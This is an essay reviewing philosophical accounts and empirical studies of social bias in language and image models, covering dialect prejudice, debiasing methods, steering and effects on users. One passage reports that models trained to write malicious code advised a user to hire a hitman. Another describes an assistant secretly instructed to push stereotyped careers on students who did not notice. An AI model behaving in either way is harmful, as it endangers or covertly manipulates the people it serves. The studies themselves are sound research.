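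Gendler's next example is the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were black. The woman wronged Franklin even though her assumption that he was an attendant fit the base rate.

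Gendler concludes from such cases that people who live in a racially unequal society and reject its hierarchy must either avoid learning certain true statistics, which makes their estimates worse, or learn them and use mental effort to hold back the associations that come with them. As evidence of this effort, Gendler cites experiments in which white students spoke with either a black or a white experimenter, then had to name the ink colour of words while ignoring the words themselves. Those who had met the black experimenter did worse on average, especially if an earlier test had shown that they readily associated black people with negative words.

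In other experiments, people avoided the knowledge. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that participants let insurers charge more in risky neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. Many, especially liberals, then rejected the same figures. Gendler concludes bleakly that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

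The philosopher Jennifer Saul has objected that this conclusion supports a popular story in which opponents of racism refuse to face facts. That may be a reason to state it carefully, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. A better reply comes from Franklin's own account, in which he was wearing a suit and told the woman that all the attendants were in uniform. Most black men in the club were staff, but if Franklin was right, hardly any black men out of uniform were. If the woman had used all her evidence, her guess would have been more accurate and fairer. This reply works whenever someone has overlooked better evidence, but it does not help with the noisy recording, where there is no other evidence.

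### Stakes and patterns

Basu (2020), in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, denies that the demands of morality and evidence conflict at all. Basu first considers other responses. One is that morality and evidence each make their own demands and nothing settles what to do overall. But if a child is drowning and a bystander would rather stay dry, we don't think that morality and self-interest merely give two separate answers. Another is to rank one of morality and evidence above the other, but that requires saying which standard justifies the ranking.

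Basu prefers a view called moral encroachment, on which a person needs more evidence to believe something when being wrong would be morally worse. A non-moral case illustrates the idea. You ask your wife whether the bank is open on Saturday, and she thinks it is. Her answer is enough if you are in no hurry to deposit a cheque, but not if you will face overdraft fees unless you deposit it before Monday. Similarly, the belief that a black man outside a restaurant is the valet carries a moral risk because it treats him unfairly, so a statistic about valets is not enough to justify it. On this view, accuracy and fairness do not conflict, because fairness helps determine how much evidence a belief needs.

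This faces several objections:

- People would have to be constantly on guard when forming beliefs about black men but could relax about white men, which seems unfair in its own way. Basu answers that moral stakes can also lower the standard, for example when people routinely disbelieve victims of sexual assault. But then someone has to say when the standard rises and when it falls, and a person could adjust it to suit a conclusion.
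- The view is very demanding, since almost any belief about a stranger that rests on race would need extra evidence. Basu accepts this, on the ground that morality is demanding.
- Most versions assume that the statistic is good evidence and look only at the moral circumstances, as *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?* complains. Often the statistic itself deserves the scrutiny.

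Another problem is that if the moral stakes only raise the required probability, a strong enough statistic will still meet it. Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, points out that one can make it as likely as one wants that Franklin was an attendant by imagining more black attendants. But the woman's assumption doesn't seem to become acceptable once there are enough of them.

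Bolinger therefore looks at what people do with a probability. Accepting a claim, in this sense, means treating the question as closed and acting as if the claim were true. A person can be entitled to do this by having evidence strong enough that, given the harm a mistake would do, certainty would not change the best choice. Handing Franklin the ticket would have been best if the woman had been certain he was an attendant, but she could not be certain and a mistake would insult him, so she should have waited for someone in uniform.

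A legal example shows why a mistake can do more harm than it seems to. Suppose a bus injures someone in a town where Blue Bus runs 90% of the buses. It seems wrong for a court to hold Blue Bus liable on that figure alone. Yet if two companies had equal shares and a witness who was right 80% of the time said the bus was blue, the court could rely on the witness, even though the probability that Blue Bus was responsible is lower. Bolinger explains the difference by who bears the errors. Ruling by market share would make Blue Bus liable for every crash that lacked better evidence, while a witness's mistakes would not all fall on one company.

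Racial generalisations concentrate errors in the same way. One guest who mistakes Franklin for an attendant does limited harm, but many people make the same guess about the same men, and together their mistakes deprive those men of status and opportunities. The same is true of the noisy hospital recordings, where the policy with the fewest errors makes all of them about male nurses. On Bolinger's account, the program does nothing wrong by storing the fact that speakers usually call nurses "she". It would be at fault if it printed "she" as though the matter were settled, and seriously so if, for example, investigators later used the transcript to identify the nurse who had given a drug.

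The account does not forbid every use of a statistic. Bolinger allows someone who reads old court cases for pleasure to conclude that Blue Bus was responsible, because the conclusion has no practical consequences. A guest who wants a drink may also walk towards Franklin believing he is an attendant, if the guest knows that all staff wear nameplates and will check for one before speaking. Awkwardly, the same inference can be acceptable for an eccentric and wrong for someone who shares a common prejudice, which makes it hard for individuals to know whether their own inferences are acceptable. This is less of a problem for a language model, because one model can make the same guess about a group millions of times and so create the pattern by itself.

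### Possibilities

Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that a person can misunderstand a statistic even when the figure is correct. People who believe a statistic also have an implicit idea of the circumstances in which it would continue to hold. For example, someone may know that women hold a low share of American posts in orthopaedic surgery and wrongly assume that this reflects something permanent about women. They will then misjudge this year's trainees, or surgeons in a country with different training and hiring practices. People can make this mistake with statistics on any subject, and it helps explain why some true generalisations about groups draw objections.

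Munton (2021), in *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, asks whether there can be good reasons to misrepresent a base rate. The examples are the portrayal of minorities in children's books and rules against gender stereotypes. *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023) develops the answer, arguing that if we learn what is possible partly from what we experience, proportioning our beliefs strictly to the evidence may teach us how the world is but make it harder to see how else it could be. If a child's books showed male and female orthopaedic surgeons in their real proportions, the child would almost never see a woman in the job and might not learn that a woman can do it.

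This reason for departing from the record rests on what readers learn, rather than on anyone's feelings or on redress. But it doesn't establish how large the departure should be. One woman surgeon in a book is enough to show that the job is open to women, so it is unclear why half the surgeons should be women. Readers who take the proportions as information about the present may also conclude that the barriers have gone. Experiments could test whether readers do take them that way.

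### Accounts that apply to systems without beliefs

Many philosophers doubt that language models believe anything. If the models have no beliefs, an account that covers only the ethics of belief cannot explain what is wrong with their outputs.

The drawbacks Gendler describes depend largely on human psychology. A program doesn't tire from holding back an association, and it has no feelings about race to hide. A developer still has to either keep a statistic out of the model or let the model learn it and prevent its misuse. But Gendler's argument doesn't show that the second option must have drawbacks for a machine.

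Moral encroachment applies only partly to AI systems. A developer can adopt its practical rule and require stronger evidence before a system says something that would demean a person. But Basu's conclusion that fairness doesn't require inaccuracy relies on an idea of justified belief. In the transcription program, ignoring the base rate to be fair to male nurses would double the errors. The program could avoid those errors by leaving doubtful pronouns open, but the transcript would be less complete.

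Bolinger's account is the easiest to apply to models. Courts have no minds, but a ruling commits a court to treating something as established, which Bolinger describes as the institutional counterpart of a person accepting a claim. A system that fills in a form or rejects an application likewise acts on a claim, whatever goes on inside it. But the account applies only where there is a fact to get wrong, so it explains why a program should not assume that a particular real surgeon is a man but does not cover a surgeon in a story.

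Munton's work is more useful for stories and pictures, because the knowledge of what is possible belongs to the reader and the model need not have any. The idea that people misapply accurate statistics also gives developers a way to test a model's behaviour. They could check whether a model that correctly gives the current share of women among surgeons expects the same share among students who begin their training this year.

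### Keeping the record

Some users, such as historians, need a model that reproduces the prejudices in its sources. In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, a response to the Stochastic Parrots paper, Underwood argues that humanities researchers can treat language models as models of particular cultures. Historians usually compare the perspectives of people who were in conflict rather than seek one balanced picture of the past, so a biased dataset gives them a reason to train more models, each with a different bias. Underwood does not extend this argument to a company that offers one model to the public. Such a company has to satisfy many audiences without amplifying harmful biases or filtering out minority voices, which Underwood calls "a delicate balancing act".

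Present-day assistants serve historians poorly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that a model trained on modern text may bring modern knowledge, assumptions and norms into its portrayal of the past, however carefully a user prompts or tunes it. A corrected model could make a politician of 1913 sound more tolerant than he was. Training a model only on old text would avoid this in principle, but it is expensive. *History LLMs*, which argues for such models, adds that their developers need to select texts carefully, strictly enforce a cut-off date and test systematically for anachronism.

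Several groups have now built models trained on historical text. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. According to daily.dev, the versions stop at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 so that researchers can explore the worldviews of each period without hindsight. In an explanation quoted in the forum thread *On what data is it trained?*, the team asks readers to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913 about "peace, progress, gender roles, or empire". Removing the period's prejudices would defeat that purpose, since views on gender roles and empire are part of what the researchers want to study. The team has kept those prejudices in the models but plans to control who can access sensitive material.

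Talkie, the model of 1930 that Nelson and Einhorn questioned, is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English text, according to its makers' announcement, *Introducing talkie*. The makers hope that comparing models trained on different sources will show how training shapes a model's behaviour. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, reports that they made it conversational using instructions and answers drawn from old reference works instead of modern chat transcripts, to keep modern attitudes out. *Talkie, a 13B 'Vintage' AI Trained on Pre-1931 Texts*, from Particle.news, reports that they released it to the public with a warning about outdated and offensive views.

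Leaving prejudice in such a model does not make it an accurate record of its period. A commenter in the thread about Ranke-4B objected that text written up to 1913 could include everything since Homer, which would not represent the outlook of 1913. The imagined interviewees are also readers of newspapers, novels and political treatises, so the model may reveal little about people who could not read. Scanning adds errors too, and Particle.news reports that these are a main limit on Talkie's performance. Historians would have to check these models against other sources, as they do with any document. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes language models as historical texts themselves.

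*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, proposing a way to curate old public-domain text so that models trained on it produce fewer harmful outputs. Such curation would spoil a model meant for studying the prejudices of 1913, but it makes sense for one that will answer ordinary questions. Removing old newspapers from a training set doesn't damage the archive, because the newspapers still exist. Historians' needs are therefore a good reason to build some models that keep the prejudices of their sources, but they don't give much reason for every assistant to repeat them.

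People also use ordinary assistants to transcribe, translate and summarise what others have said, so the need to hold speakers to their words applies there too. An assistant that drops a slur from its summary of a politician's speech works like the iBlur camera. It may do more harm, because a blurred photograph at least shows that something is missing.

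## Can a model learn the record without repeating it?

An assistant can summarise a racist speech accurately only if it has learned how racists talk. Its developer wants it to keep that knowledge and still judge job applicants fairly. If one model can do both, the second premise of the argument for impossibility, that a faithful model has to reproduce the inequality in the record, is false. "Knowledge" here means only that people can get the information from the model's answers or from the numbers it computes.

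Developers can try to separate knowledge from behaviour by changing the training data, the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) or its outputs. Deery and Bailey prefer to control the outputs, so that the model itself stays accurate. Researchers have tried all three, and have had more success changing what models say about a group than changing how they judge its members.

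### Cleaning up the language

Training a model on harmless text, or blocking abuse as it writes, can hurt the people these methods are supposed to protect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tested four methods on GPT-2, all of which reduced abuse. One continued the model's training on comments that raters had labelled harmless. Two adjusted its predictions as it wrote, and the last had it write ten continuations and kept the least abusive.

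Xu and colleagues checked for other changes by measuring perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average training penalty. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts each word about as well as someone choosing blindly among 20 equally likely words. One of the methods applied while the model writes multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets in "White-Aligned English" by 2.1, and that of harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", by 4.3. The untreated model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With the other such method at full strength, the ratio rose to almost 400.

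Paid raters also compared the treated models' continuations of tweets with those of the original GPT-2. They found the treated models worse at keeping to the topic, especially when the tweet was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods used. Raters who did not know African American English often mistook it for abuse. Much real abuse is also directed at minorities, so the words for them appear more often in abusive comments than in others. Suppose 30% of comments containing the word "Muslim" are abusive, compared with 5% of other comments. A crude classifier will then treat the word itself as evidence of abuse, and may penalise someone who wishes a Muslim friend a happy Eid. OpenAI had a related problem when it filtered the training pictures for an image generator and women became rarer in the results.

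GPT-2 is very old, and perplexity rose partly because the methods were trained on news-site comments but applied to tweets. But newer methods that depend on similar labels could have the same fault. The treated models became less faithful to how many people write and also served those people worse, so the loss of fidelity did not bring equality. Xu and colleagues recommend better labels, which cost more to collect.

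### Removing gender from word vectors

A developer could instead leave the texts alone and remove the unwanted association from what the model has learned. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to do this with word embeddings. They took pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and looked for the main direction these differences shared, which they treated as the direction of gender.

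If g is a vector of length one in that direction and w is the vector for a word, the product w·g measures how far the word leans towards one sex. For a word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", the method replaces w with

w − (w·g)g.

The new vector has no gender component, because its dot product with g is w·g − w·g = 0. Words whose meaning includes a sex, such as "grandmother", keep their gender component. A further step places "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally far from neutral words such as "babysit".

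Three years later, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the bias was still there. They took the words that had leaned most strongly towards either sex before the treatment and had a program sort their treated vectors into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. The clusters matched the original leanings for more than 90% of the words.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let each word have three numbers, the first of which is its gender:

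| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.5, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.6) |
| engineer | (0.6, 0.5, −0.6) | (0, 0.5, −0.6) |

The method has set the first number to zero, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". Anyone who knows that receptionists are usually women can guess the same about nurses from the third number. A developer could delete that number too, but it may also record that nurses and receptionists both deal with the public. Removing everything that correlates with gender would remove part of what the words mean.

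The method is also hard to apply to current language models, which compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so they have no single vector for "nurse" to correct.

### Keeping the knowledge and steering the model

Researchers now often leave the information in the model and intervene while it runs. In activation steering, they find a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a property of text, such as abusiveness, and push the numbers away from that direction as the model writes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies the technique to dialect bias.

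For steering to work well, the model needs a clear representation of what it should avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore ask, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, whether developers should stop filtering out all abusive text. They cite an earlier study in which filtering made models worse at recognising abuse and at answering most kinds of questions.

The reason to expect a benefit is that a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Suppose the direction for abuse has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Then pushing the model one unit away from abuse also pushes it 0.8 units away from informality. In a very small artificial model, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature overlapped less with others as they added training examples of it.

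They then trained a series of models with about a billion parameters each, all on the same amount of text from C4, the filtered web collection. The researchers added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, in steps of 5%, and trained each version twice. To see how well the models represented abuse, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise abusive text from a model's internal numbers. The probes were somewhat more accurate on average for the model with the most 4chan text than for the one with none, and more of them were highly accurate. To steer the model, the researchers intervened in 30 of its components.

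The table below compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Both toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen's prompts are mostly about minorities, while RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to provoke abuse. The last column is the average training penalty on ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty |
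|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on data that included 4chan was more abusive than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less than half as abusive as the clean model on ToxiGen, and its penalty was only slightly higher. The advantage was smaller on the other test and disappeared under heavier steering. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar penalties and scored 14.28 and 13.33, respectively. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more abusive again.

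Training on pairs of better and worse answers, like steering, worked better after some exposure to abuse. It left the clean model with a ToxiGen score of 38.86 and the 10% model with 27.45.

Strong steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25. An ideal correction would barely change it. The approach also makes safety depend on the later correction. If a company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can turn the steering off and use a model that is more abusive than one trained on clean text.

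Li and colleagues measured abusive language rather than stereotypes. Abuse often has its own vocabulary, so it may be easier to isolate than the assumption that a nurse is a woman. Still, their experiment is good evidence that a model's harmful output can be reduced without limiting what the model learns about the harm.

### Praising a group and penalising its dialect

Most commercial developers rely on post-training to control their models' outputs. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed how uneven the result can be. The researchers gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and compared the adjectives, jobs and verdicts that the models linked to the writers. No prompt mentioned race, and some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning,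 such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy".

When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". But it most strongly linked tweets in African American English to "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. The researchers then gave the models imaginary trials that no real court would hold, in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The dialect should not have affected the verdict, but the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in it and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. They sentenced to death 27.7% of murderers who wrote in the dialect and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

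Training on human feedback seems to have improved only the direct answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For writers of the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less open prejudice against African Americans, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect's speakers.

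Hofmann and colleagues attribute the gap to what developers look for. People know that the web contains open racism, so developers filter it out and raters mark it down. Few of them check for prejudice against a dialect, so it passes from the training text into the model.

They also report that the models' hidden stereotypes were worse than any researchers had recorded in Americans since 1933. The comparison is less striking than it sounds because the studies of Americans asked about African Americans by name. Human listeners are prejudiced against the dialect too. In one experiment, people found the same Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when he gave his alibi in African American English. A model that penalises the dialect may therefore be reproducing the record quite faithfully.

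The problem persisted in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that Törnberg had written in both varieties of English. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

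On average, the models judged the tone professional 77 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. The question about tone is ambiguous, because a model's answer might describe how employers see the dialect. The answers about the writers themselves are harder to excuse. The models rated these writers hireable about 31 points less often, and 16 of the 19 models rated them less intelligent.

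Törnberg also put different names into otherwise identical biographies. This time, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by an average of 3 points, but 18 still rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that companies have corrected only the bias that auditors test for most often, but companies do not publish enough about their training to establish the cause. An auditor who changed only the names on job applications would conclude that the models slightly favour Black applicants, and would miss a penalty ten times as large for applicants who write in the dialect.

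Employers usually compare applicants with one another, and comparison makes the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between the dialects were larger when a model rated both tweets together than when it rated each alone. For DeepSeek-V3, one of the three, the standardised gaps grew by 52% on average.

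Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gaps in these direct comparisons. Kondapally's group see a conflict between this result and Hofmann's finding that open prejudice is milder, but the two experiments used different prompts. Hofmann's named African Americans, whom the models had apparently learned to praise. Kondapally's named a dialect and asked about a piece of writing, which seems not to have triggered the same response.

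Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias through training. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to give tweets in African American English the same scores it had given the standard English versions. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gaps shrank for about half of the traits. The improvement did not reliably carry over to the slightly different task of comparing tweets side by side, where the gaps shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

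### Biased associations in models that pass the tests

Similar results exist for stereotypes about sex, religion and health. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard tests but showed bias on a new one. They based the new test on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words when, for example, men's names share a key with words about careers.

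A language model has no reaction times of this kind, so the new test asks it to write a name next to each word on a list. The names might be Ben and Julia, with half the words about careers and half about family. The score is the share of career words given to Ben plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus one. It ranges from −1, if the model always reverses the stereotype, to 1, if it always follows it. A model that gives Ben five of seven career words and Julia three of seven family words scores 5/7 + 3/7 − 1 = 0.14. Across the models Bai and colleagues tested, 15 of 21 stereotypes produced significant scores in the expected direction.

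A model with a high score would not necessarily treat anyone unfairly. It might be correctly answering the test as a question about which words usually go together, in which case the test measures its knowledge of the record. But the scores do seem to matter for behaviour, because *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Bai's group as finding that they predict a model's decisions.

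Some later models score much lower if they reason before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test for the 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs for each model and stereotype. Reasoning reduced the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, scored 0.41, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that gap. Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.3.

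Apsel and Jones then used words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative ones. People "restore" peace and health, for example, but "cause" damage and illness. The models linked such words with pleasant or unpleasant ones, as people do, and reasoning did not weaken these links, so it did not suppress associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in the values that developers taught the models, which cover race and sex but not which words a verb usually appears with. They caution that the models might only have become better at this test.

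### Can a model tell a meaning from a stereotype?

The selective effect of reasoning is relevant to an argument that no language model can be free of harmful bias. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) starts from three facts about nurses in present-day America. A nurse works in health care, probably wears blue at work, and probably wears a dress on formal occasions. The first fact is part of the word's meaning, while the others could change. It is fine to use blue clothes as a clue that someone in a hospital is a nurse. But a party guest should not assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics support the guess.

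Next-word training rewards a model in the same way for learning each of the three patterns. Resnik concludes that the model has no basis for distinguishing what a word means from what happens to be true, or a harmless generalisation from an objectionable one.

Resnik doubts that post-training can repair this. Raters have biases of their own, and norms change. The usual procedure also penalises a model for moving too far from its original state, which limits how much bias the training can remove. A change in one place can also have effects elsewhere, which Resnik compares to squeezing a balloon. He cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious code. One model then advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Resnik would prefer models that represent the stable meaning of a word separately from the contexts in which people use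 it.

Resnik is right that the training penalty depends only on the probabilities of words, but his conclusion does not follow, because people write differently about the three facts. They often mention male nurses, but hardly ever a nurse whose job has nothing to do with health. Many writers call it a stereotype to assume that nurses are women, but nobody says this about assuming that nurses look after patients. A model that predicts this text well has to learn something about how the facts differ.

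Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference and give unbiased answers when asked directly. A current assistant can explain that people tend to picture nurses as women, attribute this to custom and history, and avoid assuming the sex of a nurse in a user's question. Resnik replies that such answers do not reveal the model's internal representations, and he points to Hofmann's results. He wants evidence about how the model works in addition to better scores.

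This reply is a fair warning to auditors, since no number of good answers can prove a model unbiased, even though a single clear failure shows that it is biased. But the reply does not support the claim that models cannot draw the distinction at all. In Apsel and Jones's experiments, Claude dropped much of the association between names and careers but kept the one between "restore" and pleasant words. Something in its training enabled it to treat an objectionable pattern differently from a harmless one. That may have been post-training, in which case Resnik could still be right about the first stage of training.

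A weaker version of his argument still holds, which is that nothing in next-word training ensures that a model will act on the distinction when it matters. Resnik's own definition of harmful bias suggests a test, which is to compare a model's outputs with those it would give if it could not use information such as a person's sex. (The printed formula takes the reciprocal of the KL divergence between the two, which would make a model that ignored sex infinitely biased, so he presumably means the divergence itself.) Researchers approximate this comparison by changing only the dialect of a text and checking whether the model's judgement changes, which it usually does in the models tested so far.

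### How far the separation goes

The second premise of the impossibility argument is false as a general rule. GPT-4's judgements of African American dialect show that it had learned the stereotypes about African Americans, yet it did not repeat them when asked about the group by name. The models that Plečko and colleagues tested likewise stated many proportions more accurately than they reproduced them in their answers. But this gap between what a model has learned and what it repeats may appear in one task and not in another.

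Bias may be one case of a wider problem. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to give a model the values its developers intend. The team wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is not about social bias, but the models that favoured applicants with Black names but rejected those who wrote in African American English fit this pattern.

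The team now puts more effort into tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Their text therefore reveals less about how they reached an answer. Such a tool might eventually show whether a model has treated an applicant's dialect as a sign of low intelligence. Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

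For now, to find out whether a model will treat applicants fairly, an employer has to test how it ranks them when their dialects as well as their names are varied. Asking the model what it thinks of African Americans isn't enough, because GPT-4 answered that question well and still marked down people who wrote in African American English.

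## How do biased and corrected outputs affect the people who see them?

A model that marks down job applicants for their dialect harms them directly, but a picture of a surgeon can do harm only by changing what people believe or do. People who want to correct such pictures assume that repeating an unequal pattern helps sustain it, while those who object assume that hiding the pattern misleads people about the world. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, mostly with pictures of people at work.

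### What people infer from pictures

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked Americans what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a page of image search results with a mix of men and women that the researchers had chosen, and immediately asked again. People's first estimates closely followed the labour statistics. Their second estimates depended mostly on their first, but also slightly on the pictures. For every 10 percentage points higher women's share of the pictures was, the second estimate was 0.7 points higher. If the same held for surgeons, 18% of whom are women, people who saw a page showing half women would estimate women's share about two points higher than if the page had shown 18%.

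Pictures have much more influence when people know little about a job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) used occupations that few Americans have heard of, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They based the proportions of men and women in the pictures on Google image searches for "person" in 52 countries, where men tended to dominate the results more in countries with greater gender inequality. Each of 130 participants saw some occupations with 90% men and others with equal numbers of men and women. Participants then judged a woman more likely to hold the job in 31% of cases after male-dominated pages and 58% after balanced ones. When they chose between a man and a woman for the job, they picked the woman about 25 percentage points more often after a balanced page, which brought her share significantly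 above half.

Most of this difference came from the balanced pages. People had assumed from the start that the workers were probably men, and the male-dominated pages left that belief roughly unchanged. In a follow-up with 137 people, pages with 90% men did strengthen the belief, but pages with 70% women weakened it about three times as much.

Pictures may also affect people more than text does, partly because a photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's sex, which a sentence can leave out. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans search Google. Some looked up pictures of 22 occupations each, some looked up news text about 22 occupations each, and the rest looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated occupations on a scale from −1 (associated with women) to 1 (associated with men). On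 average, the picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from neutral than either other group's, a difference of 3% of the scale. Looking up text made no measurable difference.

Online images also exaggerate the proportion of men in occupations. Across 685 occupations, Guilbeault's group measured an average of 0.08 on the same scale in American labour statistics (about 54% men) and 0.15 in Google's images (about 57.5% men).

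### Experiments with generative models

Image generators can exaggerate far more than that. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers, although men of all races together hold only 44.3% of such jobs in the United States. In the paper's experiment, 100 participants repeatedly looked at six faces that differed in race and sex and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, some of them saw the generated pictures, for a second and a half at a time. They picked white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise, and the change differed between the groups by just under half a standard deviation.

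*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which seeing an inclusive mix of AI-generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, and seeing a non-inclusive mix increased them.

A larger set of experiments found that stereotyped pictures did not increase implicit bias. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) had 1,881 people across three studies try what they believed was a new image generator. In the main conditions, participants saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations, then took an Implicit Association Test of how strongly they associated men with brilliance. Those who saw stereotyped pictures, such as four male physicists and four female nurses, showed no more bias than those who saw pictures of birds and DVDs. Showing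 two men and two women per occupation did not reduce the bias. Only reversing the stereotype, with four female physicists and four male nurses, reduced it. Fewer than 5% of participants wanted a generator to do that.

Writing assistants can have larger effects. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The male and female profiles differed only in name and pronouns. One group wrote without AI, one used an assistant with neutral instructions, and one used an assistant secretly instructed to suggest stereotypical careers. The career matched the stereotype in 45% of the plans written without AI, 39% of those written with the neutral assistant and 71% of those written with the biased one. The biased assistant also led students to describe women as less driven and independent, but hardly changed how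 they described men. None of the students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

This assistant was deliberately biased, so its effect is probably larger than an ordinary product's. The neutral assistant's 39% does not differ significantly from the 45% without AI. Students who used it recommended male-dominated careers for about 60% of both men and women, so a low rate of stereotypical suggestions for women can mean that students are recommending those careers to everyone.

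Brief suggestions have less influence. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people wrote short stories, most of them with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. People who wrote without suggestions created about 15 male presidents for every female one. Suggestions that always favoured a man did not significantly change what people wrote. When the suggestions always favoured a woman, the number of male presidents per female president fell to 2.4, and the same ratio for doctors fell from 6.3 to 1.2. Men still outnumbered women in both roles because writers often rejected the suggestions that went against the stereotype.

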